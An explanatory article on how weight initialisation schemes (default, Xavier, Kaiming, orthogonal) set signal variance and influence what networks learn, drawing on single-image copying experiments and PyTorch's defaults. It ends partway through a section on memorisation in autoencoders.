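# How weight initialisation shapes what a trained neural network learns

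## What is weight initialisation, and how could it affect what a network learns?

Weight initialisation is the step that sets a neural network's starting numbers before training. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, most of them weights. Training changes those numbers little by little until the function's outputs match a set of examples. In practice, a program draws the starting numbers at random according to a rule called the initialisation scheme. Four schemes are in common use: the default (whatever a software framework or a paper uses when nobody picks a scheme), Xavier, Kaiming and orthogonal.

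Researchers designed most of these schemes to get training to work at all. But the choice of scheme can also influence which function the trained network computes, even among networks that fit the training examples equally well. A very small network can show how this could happen.

### A small network

A simple example is a network whose task is to return the two numbers it receives, which could be the brightness of two pixels. It has four hidden units between input and output. Each hidden unit multiplies each input by a weight, sums the results, and adds another adjustable number, its bias term. It then applies a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Each of the two output units takes a weighted sum of the four hidden values and adds its own bias term, with no ReLU. The network therefore has sixteen weights and six bias terms,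 or 22 adjustable numbers.

Units that work side by side form a layer, and deep networks stack many layers. Without the ReLU or another nonlinear function between layers, two weighted sums in a row would amount to a single weighted sum with different weights, so the extra layer would not let the network express anything new.

*Identity Crisis* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2019) gives a construction showing that this network can reproduce its input. Every bias is zero. Two hidden units each receive one of the two inputs with a weight of 1, and the other two receive the same inputs with a weight of −1. After the ReLU, the first pair holds the positive part of each input and the second pair holds the size of its negative part. Each output unit then subtracts the size of the negative part from the positive part. For the input (−2, 5), the hidden values are 0, 5, 2 and 0, and the outputs are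 0 − 2 = −2 and 5 − 0 = 5.

The layers in this network are fully connected, meaning that every unit receives every value from the layer before. Networks for images mostly use convolutional layers instead. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and computes the same weighted sum at every position. This takes far fewer weights. In an example from *From Fully Connected Layers to Convolutions*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, a fully connected layer from eight inputs to eight units needs 64 weights, while a convolutional layer in which each unit receives only the value at its own position and its two neighbours needs three. Real layers apply many filters at once, and the output of each filter is called a channel. To copy an image, a convolutional layer needs only a filter with a 1 in the centre and zeros everywhere else.

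### Training, and why the start must be random

Training needs a loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. For the copying task, it can be the average squared difference between output and input. Gradient descent works out how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, shifts all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. The size of the step depends on a setting called the learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does the same with a small random batch of examples at each step, which takes less computation per step and adds some noise to the updates. Both methods only adjust existing weights, so the weights need starting values.

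Equal starting weights make a bad initialisation. If all four hidden units start with identical incoming weights and identical outgoing weights, they compute the same value and receive the same gradient, so they stay identical however long training runs. The layer can then compute no more than a single unit could, and one hidden value can't carry two unrelated pixels to the output. Dive into Deep Learning's *Numerical Stability and Initialization* includes a numerical check on a layer of sixteen units. With equal starting weights, the largest difference between two units' gradients was 0.00. With random weights of the same typical size, it was between 0.09 and 0.21, depending on the software framework. Setting every weight to zero causes the same problem, and in the words of a textbook chapter from MIT it "would be a disaster". Drawing the weights at random makes the units differ and takes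 little compute.

### Many weight settings fit the same data

Suppose we train the small network on a single example, the pair (3, 1). Its outputs must be 3 and 1, and it has 22 adjustable numbers with which to produce them. A network with more adjustable numbers than the data can pin down is called overparameterised. *A Farewell to the Bias-Variance Tradeoff?* (Dar, Muthukumar and Baraniuk, 2021) describes overparameterised models as complex enough to fit even noisy training data perfectly. The imbalance can be much larger than in this example. One of the networks in *Identity Crisis* has about 1.2 million weights and was trained on a single image of 784 pixels.

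When a network has far more weights than it needs, many weight settings fit the data perfectly. Some of these settings compute the same function. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves the function unchanged, and so does doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights. The initial weights can affect which of these equivalent settings training reaches. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (2026) proves this for two-layer networks that learn a plain weighted sum of their inputs. When the initial weights are small enough, SGD turns every hidden unit towards one of two directions, but how much of the function each unit carries depends on the initial weights.

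Other settings give the same output on the training example but different outputs on other inputs, and a user would notice the difference. Suppose a single unit has two weights, no bias term and no ReLU, and its only training example says that the input (2, 1) should produce the output 5. Any weights fit this example if twice the first plus the second equals 5, and there are infinitely many such pairs. Each step of gradient descent changes the weights by a multiple of the input, so the weights can only move along the direction (2, 1).

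Two linear units are trained on the same single example, with input (2, 1) and target 5. The first starts with weights (0, 0) and ends at (2, 1). The second starts at (−1, 2) and ends at (1, 3). Both now return exactly 5 on the training example, but they differ on a new input, (1, −2). The first returns 0, while the second returns −5, as it did before training. The new input is perpendicular to the training input, so training on that example cannot change either unit's response to it, which depends only on the initial weights.

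*Linear regression with overparameterized linear neural networks* (2025) gives the general rule for this plain linear case, which is that gradient descent ends at the fitting solution closest to the starting weights. The rule changes if each weight is itself a product of several trainable numbers. When those numbers start out small, gradient descent favours the solution whose weights have the smallest total absolute size. Here that solution is (2.5, 0), which gives 2.5 on the new input. Networks that fit the same example perfectly can therefore answer 0, −5 or 2.5, depending on their starting weights and how the network is built.

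Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner choose one function over another when both fit the training data. (It is unrelated to the bias terms inside units.) The data cannot supply this preference, because both functions fit them. Much of it comes from the architecture. Zhang and colleagues trained three networks to reproduce 60,000 images of handwritten digits, and all three also did well on digits they had not seen. On patterns that were not digits, the convolutional network came reasonably close to copying its input, but the two fully connected networks did not. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, lists initialisation alongside architecture, optimisation, data and scale among the things that shape what a network can learn and how.

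### Two jobs for one set of random numbers

So the starting weights have two jobs, and it is easy to run them together.

One purpose of initialisation is to make training possible. The textbook chapter on initialisation gives the example of a network with ten hidden layers of 256 units, trained to sort small pictures of clothing into ten categories. When the random weights are very small, with a standard deviation of 0.01, the signal shrinks at every layer until almost nothing is left by the tenth. After ten passes through the data, accuracy is still 10 percent, the same as guessing. With a standard deviation of 1, the signal grows so much that a single training step produces numbers too large for the computer to represent. Under the Kaiming scheme, which sets the spread of the weights according to the size of each layer, the same network reaches 85 to 87 percent accuracy.

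Initialisation also influences which of the many functions that fit the training data a network learns. Zhang and colleagues noted in 2019 that researchers had proposed random initialisation schemes mainly to help optimisation, but found that the schemes "also strongly affect the inductive bias of the trained models". They trained convolutional networks that were identical except for the scheme. Each learned to reproduce one image, but they behaved differently on others.

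A bad initialisation is easy to notice if it makes training impossible, because the loss doesn't fall. It is harder to notice if it steers the network towards an odd function, because the training loss can still be zero. The only way to find out then is to test the network on inputs it never trained on, with some idea of what the output should be.

### The identity and the constant function as yardsticks

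For most tasks nobody can write down the right function, which makes it hard to describe what a network has learned instead. The copying task avoids this problem. Two known functions fit a single training example perfectly but behave very differently on other inputs. The identity function returns whatever it receives, while the constant function returns the training example for every input.

The small network can compute either function. The construction above, with weights of 1 and −1, gives the identity function. Setting all sixteen weights to zero and the two output bias terms to 3 and 1 gives the constant function. Both return (3, 1) for the training pair (3, 1), but for (−2, 5) the identity function returns (−2, 5) and the constant function still returns (3, 1). A network close to the identity function has learned the rule, and one close to the constant function has memorised an answer.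 Zhang and colleagues measured this closeness by how strongly a network's output correlates with each function's output, over test images that range from unrelated to the training image to identical with it.

A single example does not establish that the identity function is correct. Someone shown only that (3, 1) goes to (3, 1) could not rule out a function that always returns (3, 1). This makes the task useful here, because any consistent lean towards one function or the other must come from the network and its training, not from the data.

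Comparing trained networks with the identity and constant functions has limits. Many networks end up near neither function and return noise, or outlines of the input. The constant function can't fit two different training examples, so with more than one example Zhang and colleagues had to judge memorisation by eye, as a tendency to output mixtures of the training images. Whether a network can compute the identity function is also a poor guide to whether training will find it. Even when networks did learn it approximately, Zhang and colleagues saw no sign that the weights resembled the simple construction of ones and minus ones.

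### Does the start leave a lasting mark?

A network with a million weights trained on one image has about as much freedom as a network could have. Ordinary training uses far more data, adds noise, and often includes weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, including whatever remains of their initial values. The main question is therefore whether the choice of initialisation scheme still affects the function a network computes after ordinary training, and if so, how. Researchers currently hold two positions on this.

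On one view, a network's initial weights have a lasting effect on the trained network. The differences between initialisation schemes in the copying task support this view, as does more recent work on transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. In *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026), researchers found a pattern in the last hidden layer of trained transformers that each model had inherited from its own random initial weights. The pattern was weak, but reliable enough to identify the model.

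On the other view, good training erases the effects of initialisation, which matters mainly because it makes training possible. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) make this case for image classifiers in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*. They varied the overall size of the initial weights and found large differences in test accuracy after slow, plain SGD, but none after a well-tuned training recipe. They conclude that whether the effects of initialisation last depends on how the network is trained.

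The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. Das and colleagues tested whether the size of the initial weights still changes accuracy, while the transformer study tested whether any trace of a particular random draw remains inside the network. A trace could remain in the hidden layer without affecting accuracy. Two networks could also score the same on a test set but give different answers to inputs unlike any in it, as the two units that started from different weights did on (1, −2).

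## What do the default, Xavier, Kaiming and orthogonal schemes set?

The schemes differ mainly in one number per layer, the variance of the random weights. All four centre the weights on zero, so the variance is the average squared weight. It determines whether values shrink, grow or keep their size as they pass from one layer to the next, and a short calculation can predict this before training starts. The orthogonal scheme also fixes how the weights within a layer relate to one another.

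### From one layer to the next

A unit with zero bias multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. The number of inputs it receives is the layer's fan-in. In a convolutional layer, the fan-in is the number of input channels times the filter's area, so a 5×5 filter over 128 channels has a fan-in of 25 × 128 = 3,200.

To see how large this sum tends to be, square it, and average over many random draws of the weights while the input stays the same. Squaring produces the square of each product, plus cross terms that each contain two different weights. The weights are independent and average zero, so every cross term averages to zero. Each squared product averages to the weight variance times the squared input. Adding them up gives:

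mean squared sum = fan-in × weight variance × mean squared input

With 100 inputs whose mean square is 1 and a weight variance of 0.01, the weighted sum has a mean square of 100 × 0.01 × 1 = 1, the same as the inputs.

Then comes the ReLU. Each weight is as likely to be positive as negative, so a sum of 3 is as likely as a sum of −3. The ReLU sets the negative sums to zero, which on average removes half of the squared signal. Each layer therefore multiplies the mean squared signal by:

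½ × fan-in × weight variance

In the example this factor is ½. The factors of successive layers multiply, so twenty such layers reduce the mean squared signal to about a millionth of what it was. The typical size of a value is the square root of the mean square, so it falls to about a thousandth.

He, Zhang and colleagues built their scheme on this calculation in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015). They pointed out that it must use the mean square of a layer's inputs, not their variance. The two are equal only for values that average zero, and a ReLU's output is never negative. If the sums entering a ReLU follow a bell curve centred on zero with variance 1, its outputs have a mean square of 0.5 but a variance of only about 0.34.

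Training also computes how the loss depends on each hidden value, working from the last layer to the first. The gradient at one input of a layer is a weighted sum of the gradients at all the outputs that the input feeds. The number of those outputs is the fan-out, which for a convolution is the number of output channels times the filter area. The same reasoning gives a backward factor of ½ × fan-out × weight variance. The ½ has a different origin here, because a ReLU passes the gradient on unchanged if its unit is active and blocks it otherwise, and half of the units are active. This step needs an extra assumption, which He and colleagues make, that whether a unit is active is independent of the gradient arriving at it.

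### The Xavier compromise

In 2010, Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio published the scheme now called Xavier or Glorot initialisation. Their derivation treats the units as linear, so it omits the factor of ½ that ReLU introduces. The forward signal then keeps its size if fan-in × weight variance = 1, and the backward signal does if fan-out × weight variance = 1.

A layer can satisfy both conditions only if its fan-in equals its fan-out. For other layers Glorot and Bengio averaged the two cases. They required the forward and backward factors to average 1, so that (fan-in + fan-out) × variance = 2, which gives:

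Xavier variance = 2 / (fan-in + fan-out)

In a fully connected layer from 300 values to 100, the weights need a variance of 1/300, or about 0.0033, to keep the forward signal steady, and 1/100, or 0.01, to keep the backward signal steady. The Xavier scheme sets it to 2/(300 + 100) = 0.005, so the variance of the forward signal grows by a factor of 1.5 and that of the backward signal halves.

The linear assumption is reasonable for units such as tanh, an S-shaped function that is nearly a straight line around zero. It fails for the ReLU, which discards half of the squared signal however small the inputs are. Under the Xavier scheme, a ReLU layer with equal fan-in and fan-out therefore halves both the squared signal going forward and the squared gradient going backward.

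### Kaiming's factor of two

He and colleagues put the ½ back in. Setting ½ × fan-in × variance to 1 gives:

Kaiming variance = 2 / fan-in

Kaiming initialisation is named after Kaiming He, the paper's first author, and sets all biases to zero. The first layer has no ReLU before it, so its weights should strictly have a variance of 1/fan-in. The scheme uses 2/fan-in there too, because an extra factor of two causes trouble only when it is repeated in every layer.

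The backward calculation gives 2/fan-out instead, and He and colleagues show that either version is enough. If every layer uses 2/fan-out, each layer's forward factor is fan-in divided by fan-out, which equals its input channels divided by its output channels. One layer's output channels are the next layer's input channels, so multiplying the factors leaves only the first layer's input channels divided by the last layer's output channels. If the channels grow from 64 to 512 over the whole network, the forward signal's mean square ends at 1/8 of its starting value, whatever the depth. He and colleagues used the fan-out version for their large networks, but "Kaiming initialisation" now usually means the fan-in version.

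The calculation by Kaiming He and colleagues also explained why the VGG team had trouble training its deeper networks. Researchers at the time commonly gave every weight a standard deviation of 0.01. For a VGG network with ten convolutional layers, the formula called for standard deviations from 0.059 in the narrowest layers down to 0.021 in the widest. With 0.01 throughout, the gradient at the second layer would be about 17,000 times smaller than it should be.

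He and colleagues compared the Kaiming scheme with a version of Xavier that uses only the forward condition, 1/fan-in, on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million labelled photographs. A 30-layer network learned with Kaiming but stalled completely with Xavier. With 22 layers, both versions trained, although Kaiming's error began to fall earlier. With 14 layers, the final error rates were almost the same, at 33.82 percent for Kaiming and 33.90 percent for Xavier. The 30-layer Kaiming network ended with an error of 38.56 percent, worse than the 14-layer one.

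A signal factor of ½ shrinks a typical value about 2,000-fold over 22 layers, and the network still trained. Over 30 layers it shrinks the value about 33,000-fold, and training stopped. A factor below 1 therefore does more harm in deeper networks, though plain networks tolerate a fair amount of shrinkage. Later designs tolerate more, because many include normalisation layers, which rescale the signal as it passes. This fits the 2026 finding by Das and colleagues that the size of the initial weights stopped affecting accuracy under a well-tuned training recipe.

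### Gaussian and uniform versions

Weights with a given variance are usually drawn from either a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) or a uniform distribution, in which every value between −a and a is equally likely. The average of w² over that interval is a²/3, so a uniform draw has the right variance if a is √3 times the desired standard deviation.

| Scheme | Gaussian standard deviation | Uniform range |
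|---|---|---|
| Xavier | √(2 / (fan-in + fan-out)) | ±√(6 / (fan-in + fan-out)) |
| Kaiming | √(2 / fan-in) | ±√(6 / fan-in) |

The uniform and Gaussian versions have the same signal factors, because the derivation used only the variance of the weights and their symmetry around zero. A uniform draw never produces a weight more than 1.73 standard deviations from zero, while about one Gaussian weight in twelve lies outside that range.

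### Orthogonal matrices and the gain

The weights of a fully connected layer form a matrix with one row per output and one column per input. The Xavier and Kaiming schemes draw each entry independently, and they control signal size only on average. Any particular random matrix stretches some inputs and shrinks others. For example, a large square Gaussian matrix with entries of variance 1/fan-in nearly doubles the length of some vectors and shrinks others almost to zero.

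An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of any vector it multiplies. Saxe and colleagues proposed orthogonal initialisation in a 2013 paper on deep linear networks, where preserving length exactly lets the signal pass through many layers undistorted.

The usual way to draw one is to fill a matrix with Gaussian random numbers and apply a QR decomposition. This procedure splits the matrix into an orthogonal matrix Q and a triangular matrix R, and the scheme keeps Q. In effect it goes through the columns one at a time, removes from each column whatever points along the earlier ones, and scales what is left to length 1. (Programs also adjust some signs, so that every orthogonal matrix is equally likely.)

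For example, suppose the random columns are (3, 4) and (1, 2). Dividing (3, 4) by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8). The column (1, 2) overlaps with that direction by 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. Subtracting 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8) from it leaves (−0.32, 0.24), and dividing that by its length, 0.4, gives (−0.8, 0.6). The matrix with these two new columns turns the input (2, 1) into (0.4, 2.2). The squared length is 4 + 1 = 5 before and 0.16 + 4.84 = 5 after.

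A layer can preserve the length of every input only if it has at least as many outputs as inputs. If it has fewer, as when it maps 300 values to 100, orthogonal initialisation makes the rows perpendicular, each with length 1, and the layer preserves the length of some inputs and shrinks the rest. Convolutions are nearly always of this kind. The neural network framework PyTorch flattens a convolution's weights into a matrix with one row per output channel before making them orthogonal, according to its *torch.nn.init* documentation (2019). A 5×5 convolution with 128 channels in and out becomes a 128×3,200 matrix. Each row has length 1, so its squared entries average 1/3,200.

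The ReLU still removes half of the squared signal. The gain, a factor that multiplies all the weights after the draw, makes up for this loss. The recommended gains in the PyTorch documentation are 1 for linear layers, 5/3 for tanh and √2 for ReLU. Multiplying the weights by √2 doubles their variance, which offsets the halving.

PyTorch accepts a gain for the Xavier scheme too, and its documentation's example for the uniform Xavier function uses the ReLU gain. With that gain, and equal fan-in and fan-out, Xavier has the same variance as Kaiming. The default gain is 1 for both Xavier and orthogonal initialisation, so when a paper reports using either one without mentioning the gain, the variance is uncertain by a factor of two. Zhang and colleagues, for example, include an orthogonal scheme in their comparison without stating its gain.

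### What frameworks do when nobody chooses

By default, PyTorch initialises convolutional layers with its uniform Kaiming function, but the weights don't have the variance of 2/fan-in usually associated with that scheme. The function computes the gain as √(2 / (1 + slope²)), where the slope is a setting meant for leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by a small number instead of returning zero as an ordinary ReLU does. The default slope is √5, far steeper than anyone would use in a real unit, so the gain is √(2/6), or about 0.58, instead of √2.

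According to a comment in PyTorch's *Source code for torch.nn.modules.conv*, the default for convolutional layers is equivalent to drawing weights uniformly between −1/√(fan-in) and 1/√(fan-in). The slope parameter only serves to reproduce this range. The weights' variance is 1/(3 × fan-in), a sixth of the Kaiming variance. PyTorch's linear layers follow the same rule. PyTorch also draws biases from this range instead of setting them to zero.

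In *How to find subtle implementation details*, a forum thread from a machine-learning contest, competitors discussed why their PyTorch programs scored worse than similar programs in TensorFlow, another framework. One of them suspected the initialisation, saying that PyTorch uses uniform Kaiming by default and TensorFlow uses uniform Xavier. That is right about TensorFlow but wrong about PyTorch. For a layer with equal fan-in and fan-out, true Kaiming would give twice TensorFlow's variance, but PyTorch's default gives a third of it.

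Keras, the library through which most people use TensorFlow, draws weights from the uniform Xavier distribution. Flax, a library for Google's JAX framework, draws them from a Gaussian with its extremes cut off and a variance of 1/fan-in. Both start bias terms at zero. Moving a network from PyTorch to Flax without choosing a scheme therefore triples the weight variance.

In most large language models, the initial weights instead come from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.02, whatever the fan-in. This convention goes back at least to OpenAI's first GPT model in 2018, and the configuration files of open models such as Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025) still list the value. It equals 1/√(fan-in) for layers with 2,500 inputs and is larger than 1/√(fan-in) for wider layers.

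### A worked example

The following table applies the formulas to a 5×5 convolution with 128 channels in and 128 out, the kind used in the middle layers of the image-copying networks in *Identity Crisis*. Fan-in and fan-out are both 3,200. The last two columns assume twenty identical layers with ReLUs and zero bias terms.

| Scheme | Weight variance | Standard deviation | Factor per layer | Mean squared signal after 20 layers | Typical size after 20 layers |
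|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xavier | 1/3,200 | 0.018 | 1/2 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1/1,000 |
| Kaiming | 2/3,200 | 0.025 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PyTorch's default | 1/9,600 | 0.010 | 1/6 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1/60,000,000 |
| Orthogonal, gain 1 | 1/3,200 | 0.018 | 1/2 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1/1,000 |
| Orthogonal, gain √2 | 2/3,200 | 0.025 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The standard deviations are similar, with the largest only two and a half times the smallest. It would be hard to tell from a histogram of the weights that one network passes its input on at full size while another reduces it to almost nothing. That difference builds up over many layers. After only two layers, a typical value under PyTorch's default is still a sixth of its original size.

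The orthogonal entries in the table match the Xavier and Kaiming entries because the table shows only averages. It leaves out the feature that distinguishes orthogonal initialisation, which is that the rows of the weight matrix are perpendicular.

Padding changes these figures in a real network. Convolutional layers usually pad the edges of an image with zeros to keep the output the same size as the input, as the networks of Zhang and colleagues do. A 5×5 filter centred on a corner pixel then covers 9 real pixels and 16 zeros, so the signal is weaker in the corner than in the middle, even under the Kaiming scheme.

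The other is PyTorch's random bias terms, which have a variance of 1/9,600 in this layer. Each layer keeps a sixth of the squared signal that reaches it and adds 1/9,600 from its bias terms. After about seven layers the mean square settles at 1/8,000, which corresponds to a typical size of 0.011. Nearly all of this comes from the bias terms. The signal does not vanish, but it depends little on the input, so before training a 20-layer network of this kind returns almost the same output for every image.

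### The printed default in *Identity Crisis*

Zhang and colleagues compared the Xavier, Kaiming and orthogonal schemes with one they call the default. Their appendix gives it as a Gaussian with variance 1/(fan-in × fan-out), which matches none of the framework defaults above. For the layer in the table, the standard deviation is 1/3,200, or about 0.0003, which is about 33 times smaller than PyTorch's default.

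A network with such weights would hardly carry a signal. Each layer would multiply the signal's mean square by 1/6,400, so a typical value would shrink 80-fold. After twenty layers it would be around 10⁻³⁸ of its original size, near the lower limit of what ordinary 32-bit floating-point numbers can represent.

The formula is also hard to reconcile with the paper's own results. Zhang and colleagues report that convolutional networks of up to ten layers learned to copy images from a single example. With the printed variance, a ten-layer network could not have done so, because its eight middle layers alone would shrink the image's values to about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ of their original size. If the biases started at zero, the gradients would be similarly tiny, and the paper's two million steps of SGD at a learning rate of 0.01 would barely change the weights. If the biases started at values like PyTorch's,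 rounding errors would wipe out what was left of the image.

So the printed formula is probably a mistake, and there are two plausible candidates for what the networks used. One is PyTorch's default. The paper lists the dimensions of a convolution's weights in PyTorch's order (output channels, input channels, height, width) and uses PyTorch's names for the schemes, "Xavier normal" and "Kaiming uniform". Under PyTorch's default, the eight middle layers would shrink the signal about 1,300-fold. That is a handicap, but the 22-layer Xavier network of He and colleagues trained despite a larger one. However, PyTorch draws its default weights from a uniform distribution, while the appendix describes a Gaussian.

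The other possible explanation is a missing square root. A variance of 1/√(fan-in × fan-out) would be sensible, and it equals the Xavier variance in the middle layers. The two would differ only in the first and last layers, which connect a single image channel with 128 hidden channels.

The PyTorch reading seems more likely, since "default" usually means whatever the framework does on its own, but the paper links to no code to confirm this. The uncertainty affects only the default scheme, so any explanation of how it behaves has to allow for a standard deviation of either 0.010 or 0.018 in the middle layers. Xavier and Kaiming can still be compared with each other, because the appendix gives the standard formulas for both.

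## What does a network trained on one image learn under each scheme?

The formulas predict how a signal passes through an untrained network, but finding out what the network computes after training requires training it and testing it on new inputs. Zhang and colleagues (ICLR 2020) did this in the copying experiments mentioned earlier. In most of these experiments they kept the default scheme and varied the network. Those results come first because the comparison of schemes is hard to understand without them.

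### One handwritten 7

The training set is a single handwritten 7 from MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of digits. The 7 is both the input and the target, and the loss is the average squared difference between the output and the target. Zhang and colleagues trained each network for two million steps of SGD without weight decay. They used momentum, which adds part of the previous step to each new one.

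The initial weights play an unusually large role in this setup. Every batch contains the same image, so SGD adds no noise and the initial weights are the only source of randomness in a run. Without weight decay, nothing steadily shrinks them.

The convolutional networks have 5×5 filters and 128 channels in each hidden layer, which gives 416,000 weights with 3 layers and about 7.4 million with 20. The main fully connected networks have 2,048 ReLU units in each hidden layer.

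The researchers examined each trained network's output on a fixed set of test pictures, including other digits, blends of two digits, photographs of clothing and simple generated patterns. They also calculated the two correlation scores mentioned earlier, which measure closeness to the identity function and to the constant function. For these scores, they used images of random pixels adjusted to have a chosen correlation with the 7, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).

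The scores are most informative for unrelated test images, where a perfect copier gets 1 for closeness to the identity function and 0 for closeness to the constant function, and a perfect memoriser gets the reverse. If the test image is the 7 itself, any network that has fitted its training example gets 1 on both. If the test image has a correlation of 0.5 with the 7, even a perfect copier gets 0.5 for closeness to the constant function, so a middling score there is not a sign of memorisation. Correlation also ignores overall brightness and is poor at detecting blur. Zhang and colleagues repeated the measurements with squared error and got broadly similar results.

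### Depth

Under the default scheme, adding layers is enough to make a convolutional network memorise instead of copy. Networks with up to five layers copy new images well, apart from flaws at the borders, and a seven-layer network still makes an approximate copy. A 14-layer network returns something like the outlines of its input, which matches neither reference function. From about 15 layers the outputs start to resemble the 7, and a 20-layer network returns the 7 for any input.

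Zhang and colleagues repeated the training twice with the same image and got very similar results. They found the same progression after training on an image of a 3 or a 0. With colour photographs of a dog and an aeroplane, shallow convolutional networks again learned to copy and deep ones learned the constant function.

The information that a deep network needs for copying is hard to recover from its random layers. In an untrained 20-layer network, the shape of the input was no longer visible after about eight layers. Classifying MNIST digits by comparing each layer's values with those for labelled digits stopped working after five or six layers of the untrained network. Training recovered some of the lost information in the 14-layer network, whose later layers showed structure that had not been visible before. In the 20-layer network, it did not recover enough to connect the input to the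 output.

Training on a smaller version of the image also favoured the constant function, as did using filters large enough to cover the whole image. Moderately large filters only blurred the copies.

The number of channels affects how much a particular random draw of initial weights matters. Two channels are enough, in principle, to copy a greyscale image, but a five-layer network with three channels reproduced the 7 correctly and lost much of the centre of many other images. Three-channel networks with five or seven layers behaved like edge detectors, those with six or eight layers behaved quite differently, and deeper ones failed to train. Zhang and colleagues suggest that so few channels leave too little randomness to average out an unlucky draw. A five-layer network with 1,024 channels and about 79 million weights showed no obvious sign of overfitting.

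Fully connected networks did not learn to copy from one image at any depth. With one hidden layer, they returned something like the 7 for inputs that resembled it and noise for unrelated ones. They began to favour the constant function at three hidden layers, and with nine they returned the 7 with little noise. Linear networks, which have no ReLU, showed the same shift but needed more depth. Depth mattered more than size. A linear network with three hidden layers of 784 units has fewer weights than one with a single hidden layer of 2,048 units (2.5 million against 3.2 million), but it behaved less like a one-layer network.

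In one variant, the effect of the random starting weights depended on which layers were trained. Zhang and colleagues froze the top layer of a two-layer ReLU network at its random values and trained only the bottom layer. Given unfamiliar images, this network returned speckled noise. When they trained both layers, it tended to return the 7 instead.

### Drawing a 7 from the edges

A fully connected network can easily memorise an image such as a 7, because each output pixel has its own bias term and training can store the image in those terms. A convolutional network can't do this because it applies the same filters and bias terms at every position. If its input is uniform grey, it has almost nothing to distinguish one position from another.

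The exception is the border, where the zero padding makes the weighted sums differ from those in the middle. A 5×5 filter extends two pixels to each side, so this difference spreads two pixels further inwards with each layer and reaches the centre of a 28-pixel-wide image after seven layers.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that their 20-layer network probably uses the borders in this way, and that its last several layers draw the 7 inwards from them. Part of their evidence is that the 7 changed gradually as they increased the size of the input images, and on large images the pattern seemed to grow from the edges. They also fed test images straight into the upper ten layers, which began to draw a 7 on their own.

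Many layers therefore have to work together to produce the constant function that the network learns, so it is not a simple default that appears when training fails. The weights in the lower layers of the 20-layer network also changed during training, though less than those in shallower networks.

### More examples and skip connections

When trained on two or three images, the deep networks that had learned the constant function from one image reproduced each training digit correctly. For new images, they returned the mixtures mentioned earlier, which were sometimes closer to one training digit, depending on the input.

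With all 60,000 MNIST training images, even the deepest convolutional network, with 24 layers, learned to copy, while the fully connected networks copied only digits. The amount of data helps to explain why depth stopped mattering for the convolutional networks. The 60,000 images contain about 47 million pixel values to reproduce, which constrain the 24-layer network's 9 million or so weights much more than a single image does.

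Skip connections also favour copying. A skip connection adds a block's input to its output, so a block that computes nothing useful still passes its input on. Zhang and colleagues added one around every two layers of their fully connected networks, which had failed to copy without skip connections. After training on one image, the networks leaned strongly towards the identity function. However, their outputs grew noisier with depth, so the layers had not learned to pass the input on unchanged.

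### Six rows in one figure

To compare schemes, Zhang and colleagues kept the convolutional design and changed only how they drew the initial weights. They tried the default scheme, Xavier and Kaiming (each in Gaussian and uniform versions), and orthogonal initialisation. Their figure shows output images for all six schemes at depths of 1, 3, 5, 14, 20 and 24 layers. The table gives their description of the results.

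| Scheme | Shallow networks | Deep networks |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Lean towards the identity function | Lean towards the constant function |
| Xavier | Lean towards the identity function, but need more layers than the default for a good-looking copy | Lean towards the constant function, much like the default |
| Kaiming | Lean towards the identity function, with heavy artefacts | "Less interpretable" than the others |
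| Orthogonal | Lean towards the identity function | No description |

The artefacts are visible flaws in the output that are not in the input. Zhang and colleagues do not distinguish between the Gaussian and uniform versions or discuss the orthogonal row separately. Their only remark that applies to that row is that every scheme leans towards the identity function in shallow networks.

The figure's image file names match PyTorch's initialisation functions, which fits the earlier guess that the default row used PyTorch's default initialisation. The names also suggest that the orthogonal row used PyTorch's standard gain of 1. If so, its middle layers had the same weight variance as the Xavier row's.

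The single-layer networks add very little to this comparison. A convolutional network with one layer has one input channel and one output channel, so it consists of a single 5×5 filter with 25 weights. Training has to fit these weights to 784 pixels, so their initial values have little or no effect on what the network learns. The claim that all schemes lean towards the identity function when shallow is therefore based mainly on the networks with three and five layers.

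Zhang and colleagues also made these judgements by eye. They had a numerical measure of closeness to both reference functions, but they did not report scores for each scheme. Their repeated runs tested the effect of depth, not the differences between schemes. The scheme comparison covers only convolutional networks and the single-image task, so it does not show whether the artefacts from Kaiming initialisation would remain after training on 60,000 images.

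The choice of optimiser also affects what the network learns. In the same appendix, Zhang and colleagues compared SGD at three learning rates with several methods that adapt the step size for each weight, such as Adam. The resulting networks all solved the task but behaved very differently on new images. A scheme with larger weights may respond differently to the same learning rate, so some of the difference between schemes could come from how each interacts with the optimiser.

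The most convincing finding is that Kaiming networks differ from the others, since Zhang and colleagues report a clear difference in both shallow and deep networks. The evidence for ranking Xavier below the default is weaker, because the ranking depends on what counts as a good-looking copy. The Kaiming result does not isolate a cause, however. Of the three schemes that draw weights independently, Kaiming has the largest variance in the middle layers, so the size of the weights alone could explain the artefacts.

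### Copying once and copying repeatedly

A network trained to return its input is called an autoencoder. At about the same time, Radhakrishnan, Yang and colleagues (2018) used a different test to study memorisation in these networks, in *Memorization in Overparameterized Autoencoders*. They repeatedly fed a network's output back in as its next input and checked where the sequence ended. A training image is an attractor if the sequence ends there from every sufficiently close starting point.

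A network can pass this test for memorisation and still return outputs close to its inputs. Suppose a network that takes and returns single numbers was trained on the number 3, and it returns 3 plus nine tenths of its input minus 3. For the input 5 it returns 4.8, which is nearly a copy. Feeding 4.8 back in gives 4.62, and after fifty rounds the output is 3.01.

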